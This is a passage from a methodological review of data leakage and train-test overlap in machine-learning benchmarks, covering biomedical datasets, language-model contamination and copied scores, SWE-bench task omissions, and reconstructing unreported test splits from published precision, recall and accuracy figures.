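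The other 24 datasets split their sources in the wrong way for the task. In one, the task is to recognise hand movements, but the same five people appear in both the training and test sets. Another task is to recognise which of five people made a movement, so the test set should contain the same people in new recording sessions. But each person took part in only one session, and the archive divided it between the two sets. A rule against shared sources would therefore be wrong for some tasks, and a reader needs to know both the sources and the intended use to judge a split.

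Swelam and colleagues couldn't find enough information about subjects or recording sessions to check 65 datasets for shared sources, so 41 is a lower bound. Anyone can download the exact test sets, the fullest level of disclosure described earlier, but without knowing the source of each example, they can't tell whether one person's data are in both the training and test sets.

Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026), in *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, examined 51 versions of drug-discovery datasets from several widely used collections. In the large majority of datasets, some molecules in the test set also appeared in the training or validation set. The Polaris collection did best, with overlap in one of its seven datasets.

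Most of the overlaps were small. Adjusted for dataset size, the highest rate was 4.95%, in data on how fast liver cells clear a drug. In a classification task, that rate could add at most about one percentage point to a true accuracy of 80%. Similar molecules may be a bigger problem. On a scale where 1 means identical chemical fingerprints, the average similarity between a test molecule and its nearest neighbour in the training and validation data was 0.49 in Polaris and 0.78 in datasets that pair drugs with target proteins. Schuh and colleagues acknowledge that high similarity isn't always an error, because researchers may want to test a known drug on a new protein.

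Some copies had conflicting labels in the training and test data. In these cases overlap lowers the score, because a model that memorised the training label gets the test example wrong. Changing the make-up of the test sets could change which model led, particularly when the share of conflicting labels increased.

Leakage can also occur when the training and test data come from separate datasets. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) trained models on ChEMBL, a large database of drug measurements, and tested them on a benchmark called DUD-E. On average, half of the benchmark's active molecules for each protein were also in the training data, though the share ranged from 1.2% to 99.1% depending on the protein. Only 0.08% of the inactive molecules overlapped, so a model could do well on some proteins just by labelling familiar molecules as active. Readers would need a description of the training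 data, as well as the test set, to detect this overlap.

Pretrained models can bring overlap with the test data into later comparisons, and language models often do so through pretraining data that their developers haven't disclosed. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) evaluates CLAMP, a model trained on drug-testing results. The researchers planned to use the published version, but CLAMP's developers had removed one benchmark's test sets from its training data, and the new comparison included others. The researchers therefore removed every molecule in their comparison from the training data and retrained CLAMP.

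These problems can affect most of the results on a benchmark. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* found evaluation problems, including leakage, in at least 17 of the 26 papers that reported scores on MassSpecGym in its first year. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) concludes that leakage and repeated molecules undermine nearly all published results on LIT-PCBA, another drug-discovery benchmark.

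### The direction of the error

An inflated score for the new model widens its published lead, while leakage that inflates the baseline's score narrows that lead and hides real progress. Suppose a new emotion-recognition model scores 70% on CREMA-D with speakers kept separate across splits and a proper validation set. It looks more than seven points worse than DGL's published 77.48%, but it is almost three points better than DGL's corrected 67.3%. Researchers who inherit a leaky split therefore have a reason to keep it, because a cleaner test would make their method look worse than the published baseline.

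Leakage can make a new model look better than a baseline when it is actually worse. If the new model's developers used the old protocol and reported 75%, it would seem to beat the corrected DGL by almost eight points. But if the protocol had inflated its score by as much as DGL's, it would score about 65% on a clean test, which is lower than the corrected DGL.

When neither paper describes its split, a reader can't tell which score is more inflated, so the comparison could be biased toward either model. Even if both teams made the same mistakes, the inflation could still differ, since the random forest and logistic regression models gained different amounts from the same leak. Assuming equal inflation is more reasonable for two versions of the same model, as in *When Does Context Help?*, where both versions had seen the same leaked molecules and differed only in the description of the target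 protein.

If the new model has a documented clean split and the baseline doesn't, leakage will normally favor the baseline. If the new model still beats the published score, leakage is unlikely to be the reason, although chance, more training data or an easier test set could be. If the new model scores lower, the result is much harder to interpret, because the baseline's score may be several points too high.

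## Language models compared through scores copied from other reports

Most developers test new language models on benchmarks with fixed, public test sets, so a reader who sees a copied score usually has a good idea which examples were used to test the baseline. But developers train their models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and rarely publish them. A reader can't tell how many of the test questions, if any, were in a baseline's training data.

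Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, trace this problem to a change in who controls the data. Benchmark designers used to fix both the training set and the test set, but now they publish a test set and each developer chooses its own training data. That data may include copies of the test questions from websites, or already public text, such as Wikipedia, that the designer used to build the test. When researchers send test questions to a model through its developer's service, the developer may also store them and train on them later.

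By the earlier formula for duplicates, a model's score is too high by q(m − a), where q is the share of test questions it saw, and m and a are its accuracies on those and on the rest. With subscript 1 for the new model and 2 for the baseline, the error in the published gap is

> q₁(m₁ − a₁) − q₂(m₂ − a₂)

Suppose two models would each correctly answer 70% of unseen questions and 90% of questions they were trained on. The new model's developers removed every test question from its training data, but the rival's training data included a quarter of them. The new model scores 70% and the rival 75%, although neither is better. Retesting the rival would still give 75%, because it was trained on those questions.

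### How often developers copy scores

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports from 2020 to 2026 on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Practice | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Took all comparison scores from other reports | 4 |
| Took some comparison scores from other reports | 18 |
| Reran the compared models under one set-up | 8 |
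| Included an evaluation by a third party | 8 |
| Stated more than one training run, or a spread across runs | 4 |
| Gave the amount of training text | 29 |
| Described the data mixture well enough to rebuild it | 2 |

None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentioned more than one training run. Türkoğlu accepts that a second full run may cost too much, but asks developers to at least state that a result comes from a single run.

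Copying looks a little less common in recent reports. Developers copied scores in 17 of the 28 reports from 2020 to 2024 and in 5 of the 12 from 2025 and 2026. They reran the compared models in 4 of the 28 earlier reports and 4 of the 12 later ones. The increase in reruns is weak evidence of improvement, because if the eight reports with reruns were scattered at random among the 40, at least four would be among the latest 12 about 17% of the time.

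Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each coded every report, supplying a word-for-word quote and a page number for each answer. A script checked that each quote appeared in the report, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The script could catch invented quotes, but it couldn't detect whether a model had misunderstood a real one. No human has checked the coding.

Türkoğlu measured the coders' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares it with the agreement expected by chance:

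> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On copied scores, the two models agreed on 82% of the reports, with a kappa of 0.73. Grok therefore decided about seven of the 40 cases, and the total of 22 could be off by a few. On the data mixture, the models agreed on 75% of the reports, but the kappa was only 0.30. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement, because both models gave one answer for most reports. Türkoğlu calls the count of two the least certain number in the paper.

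The sample is also biased, because it includes only models from one widely used software library, and only those whose documentation links to a paper. It excludes the library's least documented models and closed models such as GPT and Claude.

### Reporting of train-test overlap

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers who publish results on a public test set should also release their training data or report how much of the test set appears in it. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians publish confidence intervals. Developers would only have to check the benchmarks they choose to report.

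Zhang and colleagues surveyed the leading models of 30 developers in 2024 and found that nine met a minimum standard for reporting overlap between training and test data. Four of the nine had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their method for measuring overlap and the results. Three of those five supplied the information needed only after Zhang and colleagues asked for it. The standard was also lenient enough that OpenAI passed with an analysis of six of the eight public test sets it had used for GPT-4, and Alibaba passed with eight of 14 for Qwen2.

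In Türkoğlu's count, the coders gave the report on OLMo, one of the four open models, the lowest mark for describing the data mixture, although outsiders can inspect the data itself. Probably more than two of the 40 models therefore have training data that can be searched for test questions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about openness. None adequately disclosed overlap between its training data and its tests, not even IBM, which scored 95 overall. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the same criterion to 41 releases of open-weight and open-source models, and none passed.

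The later survey used a stricter test, so the drop from nine in 30 to none in 41 may overstate the change. Islam and Zaman gave no credit to developers who had checked only selected benchmarks, whereas Zhang and colleagues accepted partial analyses and also accepted open training data as sufficient. Islam and Zaman's sample included 14 open-source releases, some of which would probably have met the 2024 survey's criteria.

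Some developers search widely for benchmark questions in their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes scanning all the training data against 208 benchmarks. No part of the data had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. Even that small percentage could cover a whole benchmark, because it is a share of the training documents, not of the test questions. In a collection of 10 million documents, 0.026% would be 2,600 documents, enough to contain every question in a 500-question benchmark five times over. The developers remove the matching documents, so the main remaining risk is from copies that their search can't find.

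### What matching word sequences finds and misses

Developers usually search for overlap by looking for sequences of words that appear in both the test and the training data. A sequence of n words is called an n-gram. (Most developers count tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Suppose one of the clinic's test messages reads "my inhaler is empty and I cannot get a refill before Monday". It has 12 words and therefore ten 3-grams. If the training data contain "my inhaler is empty" and, elsewhere, "get a refill", three of the ten match. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to turn this into a number:

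- Binary overlap is 1, because at least one 3-gram matches.
- Jaccard overlap is 3/10, the share of 3-grams that match.
- Token overlap is 7/12, the share of words that lie inside a match.

With 8-grams, all three measures would be zero. With 13-grams, this message is too short to match anything, even an exact copy. The result depends on the matching rule, and developers use different rules.

| Model | Rule for counting a match |
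|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Any of three randomly chosen 50-character strings from the test question appears in the training data |
| Llama 3.1 | Enough of the question lies within shared 8-grams, with a separate threshold for each test set |
| Qwen2 | The question shares a 13-gram with the training data |
| Apple Intelligence | A document shares a sequence of 4 to 13 tokens with a test question, unless the sequence is very common |

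OpenAI's rule for GPT-4 checks three random strings from each question, so it can miss partial copies by chance. If the training data contain one unbroken half of a long question, each string has roughly an even chance of coming from the other half. All three would come from that half, and the rule would miss the copy, about one time in eight. Matching can also raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found matches on stock phrases from exam questions and on news articles that a benchmark had quoted.

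Exact matching can't find a question that someone has reworded or translated. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges this. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large collection of machine-translated training text, warns that translated test questions can escape detection and still raise scores.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how much such methods miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model to solve it. They covered all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the initial training text. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

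Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had at least one semantic duplicate. No single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the methods together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, also appeared verbatim in one of Olmo's training datasets. Olmo's developers had searched for overlap but missed it, and they have since fixed the error.

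To measure the effect on scores, the team trained Olmo 3 further on reworded duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR but did not rise on a related test. Training on passages that resembled the questions but were not duplicates made almost no difference. When only four in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points.

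This last result is less realistic than it sounds. The team wrote the MuSR duplicates themselves after finding none in Olmo's data, and the gains on other benchmarks were smaller. Their definition of a duplicate is also broad enough to include a more general problem with the same solution. One of their examples is a function that flattens a nested list, which any good programming course would cover. A model that learns this has arguably learned to program. The related test for MuSR was a poor check on whether the gains carried over, because it was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance.

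Exposure to test questions doesn't always raise scores. *MultiSynt/MT* compares models trained with and without documents that match test questions, and their scores stayed close throughout. The matching documents were identified by n-grams, though, so both models could still have learned from reworded questions. A reported overlap of zero therefore rules out exact copies at best, and readers can't tell from a higher figure how many points to subtract.

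### Signs of exposure in finished models

People without access to a model's training data can try to get the model to reproduce the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an attempt with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in open-source software. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

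This is good evidence that q is above zero for all three models, but OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks each could recite. GPT-5 also had the answers and might have hinted at them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. A model that couldn't recite a task might still have seen it, because developers can train a model not to reveal its training data, as Zhang and colleagues note.

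OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score 83.6%.

But by September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. If the score covers all 500 tasks with the same tests, Claude Opus 5 solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. The original fixes may have been in its training data, or it may be good at predicting what a project's programmers would have written. We can't tell which from the score alone. The top three models are only four tasks apart, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

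A more direct check is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and keep it private. If a model does worse on the new questions, and they are no harder, it probably benefited from exposure to the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The team matched them to GSM8k by the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.

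They then checked that the new test was no harder. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both tests.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 points lower. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. At 80% accuracy with about 1,200 problems in each test, the 95% margin for such a difference is 3.2 points, so a small drop in one model could be chance. Consistent drops within a family are stronger evidence of a real difference. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation partly caused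 them.

These results are now dated. The GSM1k team promised to publish the problems by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on them too. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from benchmarks whose public and private parts are less closely matched than GSM8k and GSM1k. In the study of AI agents as teammates, described earlier, scores on public and held-out tasks differed by only a few points on average.

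The gap is larger on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to Morph, a company that sells coding tools, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the top score in September 2026 on both the public tasks (61.5%) and the private tasks (51.5%), which come from commercial software. The private tasks may be harder, so the ten-point gap does not measure exposure.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark on Thai law, has a design that could show more clearly whether models have been exposed to test questions, without anyone having to write a new test. It ranks 33 models on 500 private questions and includes a second, public set with the same mix of legal topics. If later models do much better on the public set than on the private one, exposure would be a likely reason.

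### One benchmark name, different test questions

Two scores reported for the same public benchmark can cover different questions. SWE-bench's website lists an original set of 2,294 tasks, a Verified set of 500 and a Lite set of 300, as well as multilingual and multimodal sets. When OpenAI introduced the Verified set in 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it using Agentless, a program that guides a model through each task. That was twice Agentless's previous score, which came from an earlier set. A developer who copied the older score into a table of Verified results would understate GPT-4o's score by half.

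Developers have also left tasks out of the Verified set. OpenAI reported 54.6% for GPT-4.1 after omitting 23 of the 500 tasks, which would not run on its systems, and stated that the score would be 52.1% if the 23 counted as failures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9%, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that this also covered 477 tasks. The range of possible scores on the full set follows from counting the omitted tasks first as failures and then as successes:

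| Model | Tasks used | Published score | All 23 omitted tasks failed | All 23 omitted tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

Suppose another model solved 370 of the full 500 tasks, or 74.0%. It would appear to be 0.9 points behind GPT-5. But GPT-5 was scored on only 477 tasks, of which it solved about 357. If GPT-5 solved 12 or fewer of the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out, the other model would be ahead on the full set.

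Omissions of this kind were fairly common. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, Anthropic used 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI used 484. These choices weren't necessarily unfair, since a task that won't run can't test a model. But a table of copied scores under the single heading "SWE-bench Verified" would hide the differences.

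Copied scores also hide differences in prompts, tools and the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI notes that results on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on prompts and tools. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same GSM8k prompt, some scored lower than their developers had reported. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tested every model with the same tools to avoid such differences.

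## Recovering an unreported split from a paper's own numbers

A paper's published scores may let a reader work out part of its data split even if the paper doesn't describe it. For example, Kolonin and Arinicheva built a classifier that looks for ten cognitive distortions in messages people wrote to therapists. These distortions are habitual errors in thinking, such as mind reading, which means assuming without evidence that other people think badly of you. Kolonin and Arinicheva report a macro F1 of 0.38 on a dataset of 2,530 texts, against 0.32 for the baseline. They also say they couldn't tell how the baseline's validation data had been separated from its test data.

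### What the three papers disclose

Shreevastava and Foltz (2021) published the dataset in *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions*. Their annotators gave each text one dominant distortion or the label "no distortion", and could add a secondary distortion when the choice was hard. Babacan, Oğuz and Beyitoğlu (2025) reported the baseline in *Creating a Clinical Psychology Dataset with Synthetic Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the same data and on texts they generated with GPT-4.

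| | Shreevastava and Foltz | Babacan and colleagues | Kolonin and Arinicheva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 3,000 annotated | 2,523 | 2,530 |
| Split | 80/20 | 80/20 | 20% for testing, the rest 80/20 for training and validation |
| Validation set | Not mentioned | Mentioned, but not its size or source | Separate, with three versions |
| Way to rebuild the test set | None | None | Released code |
| Score for the type of distortion | Weighted F1 of at most 0.30 | Accuracy 0.6067, average F1 0.4467 | Macro F1 0.38 |

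Weighted F1 averages the classes in proportion to their size, so it isn't comparable with macro F1. The training sets probably differ too. Kolonin and Arinicheva trained each model on 64% of the texts, or about 1,619. If Babacan and colleagues trained on the full 80%, they had about 2,024, which would favour the baseline.

### The newer paper's own scores

Kolonin and Arinicheva also report what happened when they didn't keep validation and test data apart. Their model is a set of dictionaries, one for each distortion, containing words and short phrases that suggest it. The best version, which gives some entries more weight than others, scored 0.44 without the separation and 0.38 with it, a difference as large as the claimed gain over the baseline. A simpler version, which weights all entries equally, fell from 0.41 to 0.31. It would have beaten the baseline easily without the separation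 but trails it slightly when the data are kept apart.

Subtracting 0.06 from the baseline as well would be wrong. Kolonin and Arinicheva tried five phrase lengths, nine ways of scoring phrases, ten thresholds for including a phrase and nine for detecting a distortion. That makes 4,050 combinations for each version of the model, so choosing the best one on the test data could raise the score a lot. Babacan and colleagues describe a single learning rate and three passes through the training data. If they tried nothing else, they had at most three checkpoints to choose from, and choosing among them on the test set would have raised the score much less. The scores of 0.44 and 0.38 may also come from different texts, in which case part of the drop is due to chance.

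A later model in the same paper scored 0.58, but leakage may have inflated this. Kolonin and Arinicheva first built a "joint" model from the phrases that three separately trained models had in common. It scored 0.68, which they attribute to leakage, because some of the three models had learned from texts in the test data. They then removed about 90% of the phrases by hand and added others from published lists and from ChatGPT. This "cleaned" model scored 0.58 on the same texts. The cleaning probably removed many memorised phrases, but the test texts had still influenced the selection of those that remained. Only a test on new texts could show how much of the 0.58 is due to leakage, yet they recommend this model for practical use.

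The error bars also cover less uncertainty than a reader might assume. Kolonin and Arinicheva give a mean percentage error of 7%, or about 0.03 in macro F1, and treat the gain as significant because it is larger than that. In describing their method, they mention one held-out test set and three models, each trained with a different validation set removed. Any two of these models share three-quarters of their training texts. If so, the error bars cover some of the variation from training, but not the sampling error from the 506 test texts or any uncertainty in the baseline. Several figure captions instead refer to three test splits, and one describes the bars as the range across distortions. The bars can't show that range for the overall score, which is reported as 0.34 to 0.40, because the F1 for individual distortions ran from 0.0 to 0.57 on one split.

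That range conflicts with another passage. At the chosen threshold, the paper reports precision of at least 0.22 and recall of at least 0.42 for every distortion. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so no distortion could have an F1 of zero. The two passages probably describe different runs, but a reader can find the conflict without data or code.

### Rebuilding the baseline's test set

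Babacan and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 to four decimal places for each class, but not the number of texts in each class. The counts below are inferred from those scores.

We can infer the size of the test set from the reported accuracy of 0.6067, because a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of test texts must round to that figure. Of the sizes from 500 to 510, only 506 works, with 307 correct answers. A fifth of 2,530 is exactly 506. A fifth of the 2,523 texts Babacan and colleagues report is 504.6, and neither 504 nor 505 can produce the reported accuracy. They probably used a file with about 2,530 rows.

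Another passage supports this size. It reports 180 correct answers for the no-distortion class and 306 "false negatives". The class has a precision of 0.90, so the model must have labelled 200 texts as undistorted, 20 of them wrongly. The 306 can't be false negatives for this class, because its recall is 1. They must be the distorted texts that the model labelled as distorted, though often with the wrong type. Adding 180, 20 and 306 gives 506 texts.

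Precision and recall then limit the possible counts for each distortion. For overgeneralization (drawing broad conclusions from little experience), the recall is 0.6182, and the fraction with the smallest denominator that rounds to this is 34/55. The precision is 0.4096, or 34/83. The numerators must match because both count the model's correct uses of the label. The model therefore found 34 of 55 such texts and applied the label 83 times.

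For other classes, the scores fit several sets of counts. The mind-reading score could come from 17 correct out of 27, 34 out of 54 or 51 out of 81. Class sizes in the full dataset help to choose between them. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists these sizes by dominant label. There are 239 mind-reading texts, so a random fifth should contain about 48, which makes 54 the most likely count. The table applies the same rule to every class.

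| Class | Inferred precision | Inferred recall | A fifth of the full class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 180/200 | 180/180 | 186.6 |
| Overgeneralization | 34/83 | 34/55 | 47.8 |
| Mind reading | 34/52 | 34/54 | 47.8 |
| Labeling | 21/51 | 21/33 | 33.0 |
| Fortune-telling | 10/14 | 10/32 | 28.6 |
| Personalization | 9/16 | 9/30 | 30.6 |
| Should statements | 12/30 | 12/22 | 21.4 |
| Emotional reasoning | 2/11 | 2/21 | 26.8 |
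| All-or-nothing thinking | 5/32 | 5/17 | 20.0 |
| Magnification and mental filter | 0/17 | 0/62 | 63.4 |

The correct answers add up to 307, which exactly matches the accuracy. This is a check on the counts because the total was not used to choose them. Other combinations also add up to 307, but they involve unlikely class sizes. One has 81 mind-reading texts, more than five standard deviations above the expected number.

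The last row is less certain because the model got no magnification or mental-filter texts right, and a class's size can't be calculated from a score of zero. The row's 62 texts and 17 wrong predictions are what remains after subtracting the other rows from 506. But 62 is close to the expected 63.4, which supports the rest of the reconstruction.

The class sizes are also evidence that Babacan and colleagues used a simple random split. A stratified split would have put about 187 undistorted and 48 mind-reading texts in the test set. The actual counts are 180 and 54, and differences of this size are ordinary for a simple random split. Kolonin and Arinicheva report a stratified procedure, so the two test sets almost certainly contain different texts.

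### Two different tasks

The counts fit a task in which each text has one dominant label and the model must choose one of 11 answers. Kolonin and Arinicheva must have also counted 416 secondary labels, because their ten class sizes add up to 2,013 but only 1,597 texts have a distortion. Their model also scores each distortion separately and can flag any number of them in one text.

Suppose a text's dominant distortion is mind reading and its secondary distortion is labeling. If the baseline predicts "labeling", it is counted wrong for both classes. If the new model flags both distortions, it is counted right for both, assuming Kolonin and Arinicheva score it against the labels they count. Extra positive labels also tend to raise F1, by the earlier class-balance formula. A model that flagged every distortion in every text would have a macro F1 of about 0.12 with dominant labels only and 0.15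 with secondary labels included.

The reconstruction also points to a possible advantage for the baseline. By these counts, the baseline correctly separated distorted from undistorted texts in 486 of 506 cases (96%), equivalent to an F1 of 0.97. Shreevastava and Foltz reached an F1 of only 0.79 on that simpler task, and their annotators initially agreed on whether a text was distorted for 61% of the texts that two people had read.

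A better language model might explain part of this jump, but such a high score on such a subjective task is a reason to suspect leakage. The annotators had also marked which sentences contained a distortion. If Babacan and colleagues trained and tested on those sentences for distorted texts, but on whole messages for undistorted ones, the model could have separated the two by length. This is speculation, and nothing in their paper confirms it. If it is right, the model would almost never mistake an undistorted text for a distorted one, so it would make fewer false alarms in all ten classes. The baseline's score would then be too high, and the newer model's real advantage would be larger than it looks.

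### Which average did the baseline report?

Babacan and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.4467. If that were a macro F1 over the ten distortions, the baseline would beat the newer model's 0.38. Kolonin and Arinicheva noticed that 0.4467 didn't match the scores for individual classes and recalculated the average as 0.32. They suggest that the original figure could be a weighted average, which can be tested with the reconstructed counts.

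| Method of averaging | With the no-distortion class | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each class (macro) | 0.382 | 0.325 |
| Weight in proportion to class size | 0.574 | 0.369 |
| Equal weight, omitting the two classes with a score of zero | 0.466 | 0.406 |
| F1 from the pooled counts (micro) | 0.607 | 0.402 |

None of these is 0.4467, so weighting by class size doesn't explain it. The figure may come from a different run, a different formula or a typing error. Kolonin and Arinicheva were right to recalculate it, and 0.325 is the appropriate score for ten equally weighted classes. But their claim of an improvement depends on a score that the baseline paper doesn't report. Including the no-distortion class would raise the baseline to 0.382, level with the newer model's score over ten classes.

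Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis (2025) reviewed 38 studies in *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* and found that authors often failed to distinguish between macro, micro and weighted F1. They had planned to include tables comparing the studies' performance but dropped them because the tasks, labels, data and metrics differed too much.

The comparison on a second dataset, which adds 2,000 texts written by GPT-4 to the original ones, has its own problems. Kolonin and Arinicheva report a macro F1 of 0.85 on it, against 0.76 for the baseline. The baseline's results list "Labelling" and "Labeling" as two separate classes, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.42. They have no row for undistorted texts, although the accompanying text reports 186 correct answers for that class. At least one row must be missing or have the wrong name. Kolonin and Arinicheva also point out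 that all the synthetic texts effectively have one author, so a model could do well on the test set by learning GPT-4's style.

### A margin for the difference

The reconstructed counts make it possible to estimate the sampling error that the published error bars leave out. For one class, let t be the number of correct answers and e the number of errors, counting both missed texts and false alarms. Then F1 = 2t/(2t + e). If t and e vary independently, each with a variance equal to its own size (a common approximation for small counts), then

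> variance of F1 ≈ 4te(t + e) / (2t + e)⁴

For fortune-telling, t is 10 and e is 4 + 22 = 26. The variance is 0.0084 and the standard error 0.09, so the class's F1 of 0.43 is very uncertain. Adding the variances for all ten distortions, dividing by 10² and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.022 for the baseline's macro F1.

If the newer model's score has the same standard error and comes from a separate test set, the 95% margin for the gap is 1.96 × √2 × 0.022, or about 0.06. The gap between 0.38 and 0.325 is 0.055, just inside that margin. The margin is probably a little too narrow, because the calculation doesn't account for one wrong answer counting against two classes, assigns no uncertainty to the two classes with an F1 of zero, and leaves out variation from training.

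The newer paper contains one comparison without most of these problems. Kolonin and Arinicheva ran Qwen 2.5, a small seven-billion-parameter language model, on their own test data without training it for the task. It scored 0.37, only 0.01 below their best model, which was about 4,000 times faster than the language models they tested.

### Software for consistency tests

*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes free software that automates this kind of reasoning. The user enters the published scores, their precision in decimal places, and details of the presumed experiment, such as the number of positive and negative test examples. The program then checks whether any result of that experiment could have produced those scores. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) sets out the two facts the method relies on: the counts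 of right and wrong answers must add up to the size of the test set, and scores calculated from the same counts can't vary independently.

In one of their examples, a test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. The recall requires 81 true positives. The F1 then requires 150 false positives, which leaves 850 true negatives. These counts give an accuracy of (81 + 850)/1,100 = 0.8464, as reported. If the paper had reported an accuracy of 0.8474, no whole numbers would fit all three scores. The scores are also impossible if the user assumes 110 positives, because neither 89/110 (0.809) nor 90/110 (0.818) is close enough to 0.81.

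For a single test set, the program searches through all possible counts, with shortcuts to save time. Scores averaged over cross-validation folds allow too many combinations to search this way, so for those it uses integer linear programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. Version 1.0.1 covers 17 general types of experiment and has more than 20 ready-made tests for ten public medical datasets, but it did not yet support repeated random splits. An older method, DConfusion, also reconstructs results from published scores, but Kovács and Fazekas warn that it can raise false alarms because it ignores rounding and averaging.

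When the program finds an inconsistency, the scores can't have come from the experiment that the user described. Kovács and Fazekas call this evidence indisputable. But the description may be wrong, especially if the paper leaves out details that the user has to guess. A user who doesn't know the size of the test set can therefore try several sizes and discard those that produce an inconsistency, as with the 506 texts above.

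Scores reported to more decimal places let a reader rule out more test-set sizes. Among sizes around 500, only about one in 20 can produce a given accuracy to four decimal places. Any of them can produce a given accuracy to two decimal places, because one more correct answer changes the accuracy by only 0.002. Kolonin and Arinicheva's two-decimal scores would therefore be much harder to work backwards from than the baseline's.

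### Retinal images and premature births

The best-known use of these tests is in retinal vessel segmentation, where a program marks the blood vessels in a photograph of the back of the eye. Kovács and Fazekas applied them to more than 100 papers and found a flaw that biased the rankings of methods in almost all of them. The flaw concerns the field of view, the circle that the retina fills in a rectangular image. The black pixels outside the circle contain no vessels, and any reasonable method gets them right, so including them raises the accuracy.

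Suppose the circle fills 70% of the image and vessels fill 12% of the circle. A method finds 75% of the vessel pixels and correctly rejects 97% of the other pixels inside the circle. This second rate is called specificity. Its scores depend on which pixels the researchers count:

| Pixels counted | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Share of vessel pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the circle | 0.750 | 0.970 | 0.944 | 12.0% |
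| Whole image | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 8.4% |

The same output on the same test image gains 1.7 points of accuracy. A reader can find out which pixels the researchers counted even if the paper doesn't specify this. Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of vessel and other pixels, so

> share of vessel pixels = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

This gives 0.12 for the first row and 0.084, before rounding, for the second. Anyone with the public images can count the vessel pixels both ways and see which share matches. An exact list of test images would not have prevented this problem, because the two counts differ in which parts of each image they include.

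The tests can also detect some kinds of leakage. An earlier team had found 11 papers whose predictions of premature birth from electrical signals of the womb were overly optimistic because of misused oversampling, in this case a form that creates artificial examples. The team had to rebuild all 11 methods to prove it, but Kovács and Fazekas report that the mistake can be detected from the published scores alone. Oversampling before the split can leave more positives in the test set than the real dataset can supply, so the scores may be impossible to obtain with the original numbers of examples.

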